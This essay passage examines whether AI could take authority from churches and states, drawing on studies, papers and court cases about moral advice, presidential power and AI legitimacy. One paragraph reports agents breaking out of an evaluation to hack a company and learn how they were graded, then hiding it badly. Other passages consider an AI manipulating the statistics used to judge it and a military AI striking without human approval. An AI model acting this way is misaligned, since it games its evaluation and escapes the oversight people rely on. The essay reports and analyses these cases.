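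In a second study, 490 people talked to a chatbot before it advised them on one of the dilemmas. It gave half of them sensible answers and the rest nearly useless ones, telling one person with lazy teammates to try interpretive dance and potted plants. When it then gave normal advice about the dilemma, both groups changed their minds by similar amounts. In a third study, a recommendation with good reasons was no more persuasive than one with no reasons, but patently absurd reasons seemed to put people off.

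Authority depends on who issues a directive, and these participants hardly cared whether the advice came from a philosopher, a good chatbot or a bad one. They took the AI's word without needing an argument, which looks a little like deference, but they also seem to have rejected plainly foolish advice. The chatbot would therefore fail Weber's test, which is whether people obey orders regardless of their content.

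*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a much larger study, found the same gap between trust and influence among 6,896 people in 12 countries. Participants generally trusted human advisers more than AI but still shifted their judgments towards the AI's advice. The shift was greatest when the advice appealed to duties and rules rather than to the best overall result. Many religions teach morality through duties and rules, so an AI that gave advice in those terms might be especially persuasive to believers.

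None of these participants had much to lose. Suppose the church tribunal refuses the annulment, and the chatbot tells the woman that a civil wedding would be reasonable. If she goes ahead, she may simply have wanted to marry and welcomed the support. We would have better evidence of the AI's authority if the tribunal granted the annulment but the chatbot advised her against the marriage, and she gave it up although she still wanted it. People have made such sacrifices for churches for centuries. A chatbot would struggle to demand them, because a user who dislikes its answer can reword the question or open a different app.

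AI that influences people without being obeyed still matters more to a church than to a state. A church asks for belief, so it loses something whenever its members change their minds, even if they never follow anyone else's instructions. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which biased AI writing assistants shifted users' views on social issues just by suggesting how to complete their sentences. If a chatbot gradually persuaded Catholics that divorce wasn't a serious matter, the tribunal would keep its powers, but fewer people would ask it to use them.

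### AI as an object of worship

Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on Google's self-driving cars, founded a church called Way of the Future in 2015. Its stated purpose was to develop and promote a "Godhead" based on AI. He expected machines to become far more intelligent than people and thought it wise to be on good terms with them when they took charge. The church never held regular services. Levandowski closed it at the end of 2020 and gave its funds, about $175,000, to the legal defence fund of the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation. In November 2023 he announced he was reviving the church and said a couple of thousand people were involved.

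That is a poor record for such a well-publicized religion, and much more capable AI has not obviously changed it. Zheng and colleagues note that millions of people use chatbots presented as spiritual guides or even deities. But a Christian who talks to an app that plays Jesus is probably still trying to reach the Jesus she already believes in, and she would be worshipping AI only if her devotion were directed at the software.

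The Catholic Church has nevertheless taken the possibility seriously. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note by two departments of the Holy See that Pope Francis approved, calls it idolatry to put a human artefact in God's place. It says AI may be more seductive than older idols because it can speak, or at least seem to, while the idols mocked in the Psalms "have mouths but do not speak". It also argues that people who worshipped AI would really be worshipping humanity, since humans make it and train it on their own writings, and that humanity would become enslaved to its own work.

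An atheist could accept a version of the last point. An AI god's commandments would depend on how people had trained it, and a company could change them in an update. Ancient priests also spoke on behalf of idols, but their worshippers did not rely on the idol's maker for continued access to it. Worship of an AI could therefore become a form of rule by its owners, unless the system had escaped their control.

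### Whether AI empties churches without replacing them

AI might also weaken religion by making it seem less necessary. In *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* (2023), Jackson, Yam and colleagues point out that people turn to religion partly for practical help. They pray when they are ill or short of money, and in many traditional societies they ask a shaman about the weather. If machines seem able to solve such problems, people may pray less.

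The researchers compared the number of industrial robots in 68 countries with the share of people who called religion an important part of their daily lives, using surveys of more than two million people between 2006 and 2019. Religiosity fell by about 3% a decade in countries with many robots and barely changed in countries with few. The pattern held after they allowed for wealth, population, mobile phones and access to electricity. They also report links between automation and religious decline across American cities and among individuals, including in eleven years of data on 69,021 New Zealanders.

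The effect is too small to empty many churches soon. If 60 people in 100 call religion important, a fall of 3% over ten years leaves 57 or 58. The international comparison also counts factory robots, which people don't consult about religious questions. Countries with many robots differ from others in ways that are hard to measure, so the comparison can't prove that the robots caused the decline.

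The timing in the United States also counts against chatbots as a major cause of religious decline so far. The share of Americans with no religion rose from 3% in 1948 to 10% in 2005, then doubled by 2020, two years before ChatGPT's release. In 2025 the Pew Research Center reported that the decline of Christianity there had slowed and might have levelled off. If chatbots were driving people out of churches, the decline should have sped up as chatbots spread, though a change that began with Generation Z could take decades to show.

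Churches have also survived earlier rivals for their members' attention. Radio and television brought famous preachers into people's homes for free, which might have drawn congregations away from ordinary preachers. Yet in Gallup's polls, church membership in the United States stayed at around 70% of adults from the 1930s to the 1990s. It fell below half only in 2020, well after broadcasting had become old technology. But broadcasting was a weaker rival than AI, because a television preacher cannot answer a viewer's question about her own marriage.

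Churches also provide more than preaching and advice. For Catholics, watching Mass on television has never been the same as receiving communion, and the Vatican declared in 2002 that "there are no sacraments on the Internet". Pope Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) describes baptism and the Eucharist as joining believers into one body. People who go to church to take communion, sing with their neighbours and have their children baptised cannot get these from an AI's explanation of scripture, however good it is.

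That protects churches only while people want to be together. Leo XIV worries less that people will mistake a chatbot for a person than that they "may gradually lose the very desire to form genuine human connections". A parish can survive if a chatbot answers theological questions better than it does, but it would have more trouble if its members no longer saw a reason to attend. Zheng and colleagues found that frequent worshippers are also frequent users of AI, which suggests that the devout have not lost this desire, but one would expect them to lose it last.

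### The rival that Leo XIV describes

Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* is an encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching. It is dated 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's encyclical on the upheavals of industrial capitalism. Leo XIV denies that AI has a moral conscience or bears responsibility for the consequences of its answers, so in his view it cannot be an authority in its own right. He is much more concerned about the companies that own AI.

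In Catholic social teaching, the principle of subsidiarity holds that higher authorities should not take over what families, local communities and associations can do for themselves. Catholics have traditionally applied it to the state. In paragraph 71, Leo XIV writes that in the digital revolution the highest level is "not the State" but major economic and technological actors. He says they have de facto power over the conditions of everyday life because they decide who gets access to their platforms and what people see there.

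Leo XIV's complaint is that these companies use their de facto power without accountability. Such power is not authority, and his complaint does not support the view that companies have replaced states. In the next paragraph he calls on states and international institutions to set fair rules for the companies, which would be pointless if he thought that states could no longer do so. Gregory VII could release a king's subjects from their oaths, but Leo has no comparable power over a technology company and has to ask governments to act.

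The same concentration of power affects religious advice. When the Catholic woman asks her chatbot about annulment, a company's staff have already influenced how it weighs the Church's rules against her happiness. They could change that balance in an afternoon for Catholics, Muslims and Jews around the world. Few of those users would notice the change, and none would regard the company as a religious authority.

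A church could respond by offering its own chatbot that answered only from approved teaching. The church would probably have to build it on a model from one of the same few companies, or on one that anyone can download. With a downloaded model, the church would at least decide when the answers changed. But it would still have to persuade its members to use the official chatbot instead of the one already on their phones, which might give them answers they liked better.

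## The argument that states and their institutions will prevail

The simplest reason to expect states to survive AI is that a state, unlike a church, can send people to switch off a chatbot that is drawing people away from it. Some writers add that AI will make governments stronger, or that states have beaten similar rivals before. Others think institutions adopt new technology slowly enough to keep it under control.

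### Force and territory

Although AI software can cross a border in seconds, the machines that run it stay where they are. A leading AI company's data centres, power supply and staff are all within some state's reach, so that state can shut the company down.

*Anthropic and Alignment*, by the technology analyst Ben Thompson, argues that the United States would use its power to overrule an AI company if it had to. Thompson published the article in Stratechery in March 2026, while the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for refusing to allow certain military uses of Claude. He calls international law fake because no body has the power to enforce it. When states disagree about what the law allows, the one with the stronger military decides, and he expects a dispute between a state and a company to end the same way.

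Amodei had compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson takes the comparison literally. The United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea, because North Korea has nuclear weapons. If a private company had developed such weapons and tried to dictate terms to the US military, the government would have every reason to destroy the company. So if AI is becoming as important as nuclear weapons, the government cannot let Anthropic decide how the military uses it. Thompson concludes that either Anthropic leaves the final decisions to Congress and the president, or the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei.

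This argument doesn't depend on democracy. Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, argued that elected leaders, not corporate executives, should control the military. Thompson agrees, but a dictator would have just as strong a motive to crush an independent power, so Thompson's reasoning also applies to China.

The government might not need to send the police to make Anthropic obey. Anthropic runs its models in data centres that belong to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which all have contracts with the Pentagon. Thompson thinks an order forbidding military contractors to do any business with Anthropic would devastate the company, though he doubts the law allows an order that broad.

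Even a state that had fallen behind in AI could do enormous damage with ordinary weapons. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced chips. Thompson warns that if China cannot buy those chips, it has less to lose by destroying the factories. If AI were as decisive as Amodei believes, China would also have a strong reason to stop anyone else from having it. If the factories were destroyed, even the company with the best software would struggle to replace its hardware.

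Thompson makes a good case that a government would want to stop a company from becoming its rival, but it is less clear that the government could do without the company. Suppose the government uses the company's AI to defend its networks and plan military operations, and would need nine months to switch to another supplier. It could shut the company down in an afternoon, but it would then be without that AI for nine months, perhaps during a war. A company that knew this might defy the government, expecting it not to carry out a threat to shut the company down.

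Amodei pointed out that, in its threats, the Pentagon was treating Claude as both a security risk and essential to national security. The Pentagon could still drop Anthropic because OpenAI was ready to supply its own models. That choice would have been much harder if Anthropic's AI had been years ahead of everyone else's, the situation that worries Cotra.

The government also has to choose when to act. Thompson concedes that current models obviously do not rival the US military, so a government that acted now would be relying on a forecast. It would needlessly lose one of its best AI developers if it destroyed a company too early, but by the time the danger was clear, it might already depend on the company.

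Few countries could use this kind of force, because few have jurisdiction over a leading AI company. Even if Thompson is right, the others have little reason to be reassured. If an American company submitted to Washington, the US government would gain power over the AI that these countries' banks and hospitals relied on. They would avoid rule by a company but become more dependent on another state.

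### Presidents and police with better tools

*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) argues that practical obstacles have restrained American presidents more than the Constitution has. It cites Harry Truman's prediction that Dwight Eisenhower, who was used to the army, would give orders in the Oval Office "and nothing will happen". One person can't supervise nearly three million employees in about 400 agencies. Officials delay orders they dislike, misread others, and often don't know what the president wants.

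Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department, thinks AI could remove these obstacles without becoming much more capable than it was in 2025. The White House could train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, then use it to check every memo in every agency against his likely views. The model could also produce a presidential opinion on matters no president has time to think about, such as wetland permits or organic food labels. The president would occasionally review a few of its decisions to keep it accurate.

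The Trump administration took a small step in this direction in early 2025, when its cost-cutting team used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to an email inviting them to resign. Anyone can download and run Llama, so Meta could not have refused the government access. A government willing to use a downloadable model therefore avoids much of the dependence on AI companies that weakens Thompson's argument, although such models are some months behind the best.

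AI could also let governments consistently enforce laws they now enforce only occasionally. Suppose a driver breaks a 55 mph speed limit 100 times a year, and the police catch him once and fine him $150. If cameras caught him every time, the same law would cost him $15,000 a year. Rozenshtein points out that legislators set penalties assuming that most minor offences will go unpunished. But the Constitution directs the president to "take care" that the laws are faithfully executed, and a president could argue that this permits, or even requires, complete enforcement.

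Three of Rozenshtein's other mechanisms rely on powers that presidents already have. Courts usually defer to a president in an emergency, and AI-assisted attacks on power grids or banks could make emergencies permanent. The First Amendment does not limit how much the government may say, so the government could send every citizen a different message about the same scandal. Secrecy rules already hide military decisions from the public. If an AI that nobody fully understands makes those decisions, even officials with access to them may be unable to explain them.

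China provides evidence that AI has already helped a government keep control. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched records of local unrest since the early 2010s with police purchases of facial recognition, and found that police bought considerably more of it in the quarter after unrest broke out.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because police buy this technology where they expect trouble. The researchers therefore looked at weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but doesn't depend on what the police buy. Weather that usually led to unrest had less effect where the police had already bought more facial recognition. AI bought by other government departments made no such difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect richer or better-run local governments. Police forces that bought more of the technology also hired fewer officers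 afterwards and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. This is an early sign of the change Carvalho fears, in which rulers need fewer people to keep order.

Two years after winning a police contract in a place with recent unrest, a Chinese facial-recognition firm had also produced about 49% more software products than it otherwise would have, and it was three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, and the technology they studied is modest compared with what AI can do now. Their later paper, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy surveillance AI from China, especially in years when they faced domestic unrest. Governments that cannot build such systems can therefore still use them, as long as China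 keeps selling them.

All this supports the claim that states will survive, but it undermines the claim that their institutions will. In the United States, Congress makes the laws, courts interpret them, and civil servants apply them with some independence from the president. If every agency followed a model's prediction of what the president wanted, the state would be more effective, but these institutions would matter much less. Rozenshtein warns that the country could become a "constitutional autocracy" without a coup. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, it would have left the narrow corridor on the despotic side.

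He suggests that the slowness that frustrates presidents is also a safeguard, because officials who can delay orders can also resist illegal ones. Congress could protect some of these officials' independence, for example by making emergency powers expire after 30 or 60 days unless it renews them. But a president can veto such a law, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

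The president might not be in charge either. If a model settled a million questions a year in his name and he reviewed ten a week, he would see about one in every 1,900. The model's answers to the rest would depend on how somebody had trained it, and that person might be a loyal aide or an engineer at the company that supplied it.

Rozenshtein imagines a cyberattack in which the problem is worse. At 3:47 in the morning, a foreign AI probes the American power grid. The US military's AI detects it, decides to counterattack, and disables the other country's air defences within three minutes. An officer learns of this at 3:51, and the president at breakfast. Rozenshtein uses the scenario to show how AI could leave Congress out of decisions about war. But the AI also acts without the president, so the power to decide does not pass from Congress to her.

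### The East India Company

Companies have governed territory and commanded armies before. Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 to trade with Asia. The company came to dominate Bengal after winning the Battle of Plassey in 1757, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes there and in neighbouring provinces. By 1803, according to the historian William Dalrymple, its private army had grown to nearly 200,000 men. It also ran courts, minted coins and made war on Indian rulers.

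Parliament brought the East India Company under control in stages. In 1772 the company ran short of money and asked the government for a loan. It got one, but in 1773 Parliament passed a law that gave ministers some oversight of how the company governed. In 1784 Parliament put the company's political decisions under a board that the government appointed. It ended the company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and its remaining trade in 1833. Much of the company's Bengal army rebelled in 1857, and the next year Parliament transferred the company's territories and troops to the Crown.

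Parliament was able to take control of the East India Company, which had its own army in India, because the company's head office was in London. Its directors lived there, its charter came up for renewal about every twenty years, and it relied on the British navy and British loans. The offices, bank accounts and executives of the leading AI companies are similarly within reach of their own governments.

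Parliament imposed its first serious controls on the East India Company eight years after the company gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal in 1765, and took over completely after 93 years. Critics usually reply that Parliament took more than 250 years to end the company's rule, but they are counting from its charter, and it was mainly a trading business for the first century and a half. Even eight years could be far too long with AI. If progress were running at ten times its normal pace, an AI company would make 80 years of normal progress in that time.

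The East India Company defeated the rulers of Bengal even though they had territory, laws and soldiers. The Mughal emperor came to live on a pension from the company. When Parliament finally took power from the company, it did not give that power back to the Indian rulers. The case therefore supports the view that a company's home government can control it, but is evidence against the view that states in general are safe from companies.

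The crisis that brought down the East India Company began with a revolt by its own Indian troops. An AI company that relied on robots and software to fight would not face such a revolt.

### The internet and national borders

In February 1996 John Perry Barlow, a Grateful Dead lyricist and co-founder of a group that campaigns for civil liberties online, published *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*. He told the world's governments that they had "no sovereignty where we gather". He had some reason to think so, because a website hosted in one country could reach people in every other, and nobody knew who its visitors were.

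*Who Controls the Internet?* (2006), by the law professors Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu, explains why governments regained control of the internet. A government often cannot reach a foreign website, but it can reach the companies that connect local people to the site. Internet providers, banks and search engines have local offices that police can visit and local assets that courts can seize.

In 2000 a French court ordered Yahoo to keep French users away from its auctions of Nazi memorabilia. Yahoo said it couldn't tell where its users were, but three experts consulted by the court reported that it could identify about 70% of French users from their internet addresses. Yahoo had a French subsidiary, so it had something to lose if it ignored the court. In January 2001 it banned such items from its auctions everywhere. China went much further, filtering traffic at its borders and holding local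 companies responsible for what their users posted.

AI depends on intermediaries too. A government that wants to control what a chatbot tells its citizens can pressure app stores, payment companies and the owners of data centres. This works less well with models that people can download, because someone who already has a model on her laptop needs no intermediary to use it. National control of the internet always had such gaps. American courts shut down the file-sharing service Napster in 2001, but people went on copying music. A state can tolerate a good deal of music piracy, but if Hammond is right about what small groups could do with AI, it could less easily tolerate gaps in its control of AI.

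Neither the East India Company nor Yahoo was more intelligent than the government it faced. When Yahoo told the French court that something was impossible, the court could check because it found experts who understood the internet as well as Yahoo did, including Vinton Cerf, who had helped design it. But if a company had an AI several years ahead of anything outside the company, and told a court that it could not make that AI refuse a certain request, the court might find nobody able to check this.

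### Why capable AI may not become powerful

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that better AI will automatically have more power, which they define in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) as the ability to change one's environment. They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable, but they think people can keep capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. A chess program can beat every human player but do nothing else, because nobody has connected it to anything else. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025), Narayanan said on a podcast that power depends on the system and on the environment people put it in, which is "something that we control".

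In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) compares AI's importance to that of the industrial revolution, so calling AI "normal" does not mean it is trivial. But industrial technologies took decades to spread, because organisations had to change before they could benefit. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers, and electricity did not show up clearly in productivity figures until nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station.

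AI spreads slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes can do serious harm. One company sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool had seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but it missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and by then a prediction was no longer useful. Even where mistakes do little harm, people can have access to AI without relying on it. In August 2024 about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

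In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra divides the delay into two parts. Developers have to wait for a system to run into real problems so they can collect data from its failures, and people may refuse to be test subjects. Self-driving cars needed more than twenty years of this, whereas the program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself.

Accountability further slows the adoption of AI and can improve the result. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of self-driving cars, where Waymo was cautious and now leads the industry, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and shut down. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to keep AI under control mainly because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes, and regulators to step in where that incentive isn't enough. More and more human work would consist of supervising AI. Parliaments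 and courts would have decades to adapt, as they did with factories.

Slow adoption helps states only if their rivals are slow too. The hospitals that hesitate over a sepsis tool have to consider regulators and lawyers, but a fraudster does not. Americans without lawyers were using chatbots to file lawsuits long before the courts had worked out how to handle these filings. Hammond fears that slow ministries will face fast opponents. The argument from slow adoption is also hard to reconcile with Rozenshtein's, because a president cannot use AI to control 400 agencies if those agencies need decades to adopt it.

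### How the argument has held up in 2026

AI has advanced very quickly since Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay, and AI agents now often finish programming jobs that would take a person a day or longer. This is consistent with the essay, which says that society could change slowly even if AI improved very fast. But Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their minds on some points.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hacking and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. Earlier that year, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had reached the internet during an evaluation and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how the evaluation was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan think known security methods would have prevented this. They still take some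 comfort from the incident, because the agents were bad at hiding what they had done and the public found out before any of them had caused serious harm.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still expect the pace of organisational change to hold back AI's effects. They call existing institutions an important source of stability but say that these "need serious reforms to keep serving their purpose". Unlike a simple prediction that institutions will prevail, this position depends on somebody carrying out the reforms.

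Narayanan has also said the framework applies "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI that rapidly improves itself. He doesn't think such a break has happened. When his colleagues had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. He also thinks a laboratory breakthrough wouldn't suddenly put everyone out of work, because its effects would still have to spread.

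Others think such a break could come soon. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gives around a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, and Daniel Kokotajlo gives a chance above 50%. Even on Erdil's lower estimate, the main condition of Narayanan's argument has around a one-in-five chance of failing within a little over two years.

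### Competition and human checks

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument has a weakness even if AI never improves itself rapidly. Institutions keep control only if they go on checking what AI does, and checking costs money. Suppose it costs a company $20 to have someone review an AI decision, and the reviewer catches every error. Reviewing all the decisions then saves the company money only if:

share of decisions that are wrong × cost to the company of each error > $20

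| Share of AI decisions that are wrong | Cost per error above which a $20 review pays |
|---|---|
| 5% | $400 |
| 1% | $2,000 |
| 0.1% | $20,000 |

The better the AI gets, the more an error has to cost the company before review is worth paying for. A company that kept reviewing everything would lose customers to cheaper rivals that had stopped, even if no one was being reckless.

*AI as Normal Technology* accepts much of this. It predicts that if people have to approve every AI decision, they will usually either start approving decisions without checking them or lose out to a less safe competitor. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer cheaper kinds of control. Auditors can test a system before and during its use, software can alert a person when something unusual happens, and a company can limit the system's access to what it needs for its job. In the example, reviewing one decision in twenty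 would cost an average of $1 per decision instead of $20, and the company would still learn how often its AI was wrong.

Regulators can also make errors more expensive for companies. This has worked in other industries where companies once competed by neglecting safety, including meatpacking, mining and aviation. It works best when people notice the errors, as they do when a self-driving car hits someone. A family that wrongly loses its benefits may never find out why. Fines also cannot deter a company from risking damage it could never pay for. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a big enough company "might take down civilization with it", and they consider such a concentration of power a bigger problem than the accident itself.

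No regulator can fine an army for removing human checks. Suppose two countries have similar drones, but only one requires a person to approve each strike. If approval takes 30 seconds and the enemy's drones can act in two, the country that requires it has to drop the rule, find a defence that doesn't depend on speed, or risk losing. An agreement could remove this pressure, but each country would need a way to verify that the other's drones wait for human approval.

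Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because much of it is secret and it follows different dynamics. That is reasonable for an essay about the economy, but it excludes the part of government that Thompson's argument depends on. If wars favoured the armies with the fewest human checks, states would still control the world's territory, but the survivors might be those whose leaders had handed the most decisions to machines.

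## Whether people would, or should, accept an AI's authority

A government can hand decisions to a machine without asking its citizens. Whether they would treat those decisions as binding is a separate question from whether they should. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, argue that theorists often confuse the legitimacy of automated decisions with public acceptance of them.

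### Raz's test

In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". Under his answer, the service conception, an authority must serve the people it directs by helping them act on reasons they already have. A directive binds you if following it helps you act on those reasons better than your own judgement would, and if acting well in the matter is more important than deciding for yourself. Even if software chose husbands better than women do, it would fail the second condition and so have no authority over whom a woman marries.

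*Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority* (Cyr, 2019) applies this theory to governments that use AI. For example, a benefits official might decide 80% of claims correctly, while an AI system decides 95% correctly. The official already has a reason to pay people who qualify and refuse those who don't, and she would act on that reason better by following the AI.

An official who treats the AI's answer as one more piece of evidence, and overrules it when she disagrees, may be wrong in most of those cases. Suppose that the two make their mistakes independently and that every claim deserves a plain yes or no. Out of 10,000 claims, they will then disagree on 2,300. The AI will be right on 1,900 of these and the official on 400.

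| What the official does (illustrative) | Correct decisions in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Uses only her own judgement | 8,000 |
| Overrules the AI whenever she disagrees | 8,000 |
| Always follows the AI | 9,500 |
| Follows the AI except when it makes a glaring mistake | 9,600 |

This is why Raz thinks a binding directive replaces the subject's own weighing of the case. If she keeps acting on her own view, she gets no benefit from the AI.

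The last row assumes that a fifth of the AI's 500 mistakes are glaring, such as refusing a living woman because a database lists her as dead. *Against Deference to Authority* uses this kind of reasoning against Raz. It argues that if good results justify obedience, people should obey out of habit but be able to make exceptions, because this produces better results than strict deference.

Raz anticipated part of this objection in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), where he distinguished clear mistakes from large ones. If a sum of whole numbers comes out as a fraction, someone can see that it is wrong without adding up the column again, but they may miss an error of several thousand. Raz left open whether clearly mistaken directives bind anyone. Either way, the official should follow the AI in most cases where she merely disagrees with it.

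### Why accuracy at one task gives no general right to rule

Raz's test applies to one person and one subject at a time. In his example, the government's rules on drug safety may not bind an expert pharmacologist, although the government still has authority over her driving. An AI that decides benefit claims well might therefore have authority over the officials who handle claims but none to set speed limits.

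The 95% figure also depends on a law that defines who qualifies. There is no similar standard for how generous benefits should be, because people who agree on every fact can still disagree about how much they owe to strangers. An AI could predict what a higher pension would cost, but its record on individual claims would not be evidence that it had set the pension at the right level.

Much of what governments do for people is coordinate them, which gives existing authorities an advantage. A driver benefits from a 55 mph limit largely because other drivers keep to it. If an AI worked out that 48 mph was safer and only she obeyed, she would be driving more slowly than everyone around her. A new authority over traffic would therefore need many people to follow it before any of them had a good reason to.

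People must also be able to judge reliably whether an authority deserves obedience. In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani argues that this condition causes trouble for Raz's theory. In the benefits office, for example, if the official marked the AI's work by her own judgement, she would agree with it on only 77% of claims, and might conclude that it was slightly worse than she was.

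The office would need a better standard, such as the decisions of a panel that spent a day on each claim. If the panel checked 500 random claims, it could estimate the AI's accuracy to within about two percentage points. This is feasible for benefit claims but not for a war or a new constitution, because each happens only once and nobody can observe what the alternative would have brought.

### The objections of Estlund, Christiano and Danaher

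In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the American philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the assumption that being correct gives someone the right to give orders. A dietician may know what her neighbour should eat, but he does nothing wrong by ignoring her. Estlund thinks political authority needs a justification that all reasonable points of view could accept, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. A Catholic and an atheist might both trust an AI to add up a claimant's income, but they are unlikely to agree on an AI to write divorce law.

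*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) describes a court ruling that drew a similar line between advising and deciding. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a program that predicted whether offenders would commit more crimes, but ruled that the program could not determine the sentence.

Estlund's objection is weaker if a legislature has told officials to follow the AI on benefit claims, because the AI then doesn't need its own right to rule.

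The American philosopher Thomas Christiano objects that rule by experts denies people an equal say. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), he argues that institutions must treat people as equals in a way they can see for themselves, because their interests conflict and their views about justice are fallible. Someone who loses a vote on pensions can see that her vote counted as much as anyone else's. If an AI set pensions instead, it might give her interests equal weight, but she would have to trust that it had.

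This argument leaves room for AI to carry out policies that voters have chosen. Christiano thinks citizens should choose society's aims and leave much of the work of achieving them to experts. But the choice of means can change the aim. An instruction to "reduce poverty" could lead to higher wages, larger benefits or pressure on poor families to move, and choosing among these is a political decision even if a program handles it as a technical one.

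In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the Irish legal scholar John Danaher used "algocracy" to mean government through computer algorithms. He argued that relying on algorithms could undermine legitimacy, even if they produced better results, because people could no longer follow the reasoning or contribute to it. He considered both resisting such systems and finding ways for people to work with them, but doubted that either would solve the problem.

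Giving the claimant a reason may not be enough to meet his worry. Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) that those in power owe explanations to the whole political community, because its members have to judge whether the power is legitimate. If a woman received a letter saying that her income was £40 too high, the public still wouldn't know whether the system was stricter with single mothers than with married couples, or who had decided that it should be.

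Lazar also rejects the idea that users give technology companies authority by accepting their terms and conditions. The companies' decisions affect other people too, and a user has no right to accept burdens on those people's behalf.

### What changes when the gap in ability is very large

The official in the benefits office can still understand the law the AI applies. Tony Rost's April 2026 paper considers an AI far more capable than any human or institution. He imagines giving it authority over a limited area, such as checking compliance with treaties, while people keep the power to suspend or replace it. He also assumes it is at least trying to do its job.

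Rost tests this arrangement against six requirements:

- legitimacy
- accountability
- people's ability to correct the AI or shut it down
- non-domination, which means that nobody holds power over people that they cannot effectively contest
- limits on the AI's remit
- the ability of the wider system to survive its failure

He finds deep problems with four of them. Better institutions might keep the AI within its remit and let society cope if it failed. But he thinks legitimacy and non-domination would need new political theory, because existing theories assume that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds.

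He distinguishes opaque systems, whose reasons are hidden but might be uncovered with better research tools, from incomprehensible ones, whose reasons people couldn't follow even if they could see them all. A patient reader can follow a difficult 200-page court judgment because she thinks in much the same way as the judge.

Rost observes that the usual checks on power would fail together under an AI that people could not evaluate. Normally, one check can make up for weakness in another. If a central bank explains itself badly, legislators can still question its governor, compare inflation with the target and appoint someone else. With such an AI running the bank, they would not understand its explanation, know what to ask it, or be able to tell whether a replacement would do better.

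Raz's theory seems to let people judge whether an AI's authority is legitimate by its record, without understanding how the AI achieved it. Rost calls this the most promising route to legitimacy for AI, but thinks it gets harder as the gap between AI and human abilities grows. The AI would change the world so much that nobody could say what would have happened without it. It might also be able to influence the statistics people used to judge it.

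His standard is demanding because an arrangement fails if it misses any one of the six requirements, although he accepts that existing independent bodies do not perfectly meet them all. He also considers only a single AI. If several independently built systems checked one another, people might learn from their disagreements, as a patient does from a second opinion.

### The best reply for AI rule

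Defenders of AI rule can answer that critics compare it with an ideal democracy. Few citizens can understand a tax code or a central bank's models, and many never meet the officials who decide their cases. In the benefits office, keeping the human in charge causes 1,500 more mistakes per 10,000 claims. A family that goes hungry because of one of those mistakes has a strong complaint against anyone who chose the less accurate process on principle.

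Rost does not share the view but says this defence "should not be dismissed". He also notes that it weakens a traditional argument against rule by a wise elite. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued that no group of people had shown the knowledge and virtue needed to govern everyone else. A superintelligent AI might have the knowledge, so critics would need to explain why its rule would be wrong even if it governed well.

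Rost replies that someone must still check whether the results are good. People would need measures that captured what they cared about, and the AI might be the only one able to tell whether the measures did. Its good record would therefore become weaker evidence as people relied more on its help to judge that record.

That reply is convincing for broad questions, such as how a society should develop over a century, but less so where ordinary people can recognise failure. Parents do not need to understand an AI's reasoning to know whether their children have enough to eat. Rost himself suggests restricting such an AI to areas where people can assess the outcomes. The case for obeying it is therefore strongest where people can check its results and take back its powers, but such an AI would hold its power on loan, like Bodin's regent.

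### What people tell pollsters

In 2021 IE University in Spain published a survey of 2,769 people in 11 countries. It asked whether they would support having fewer members of their national parliament and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. Among Europeans, 51% were in favour, including 66% in Spain, while 69% of people in Britain were against. In China 75% supported the idea, and 60% of Americans opposed it. The question combined two proposals, so someone who just wanted fewer politicians might have said yes. The survey was also done before most people had used a chatbot.

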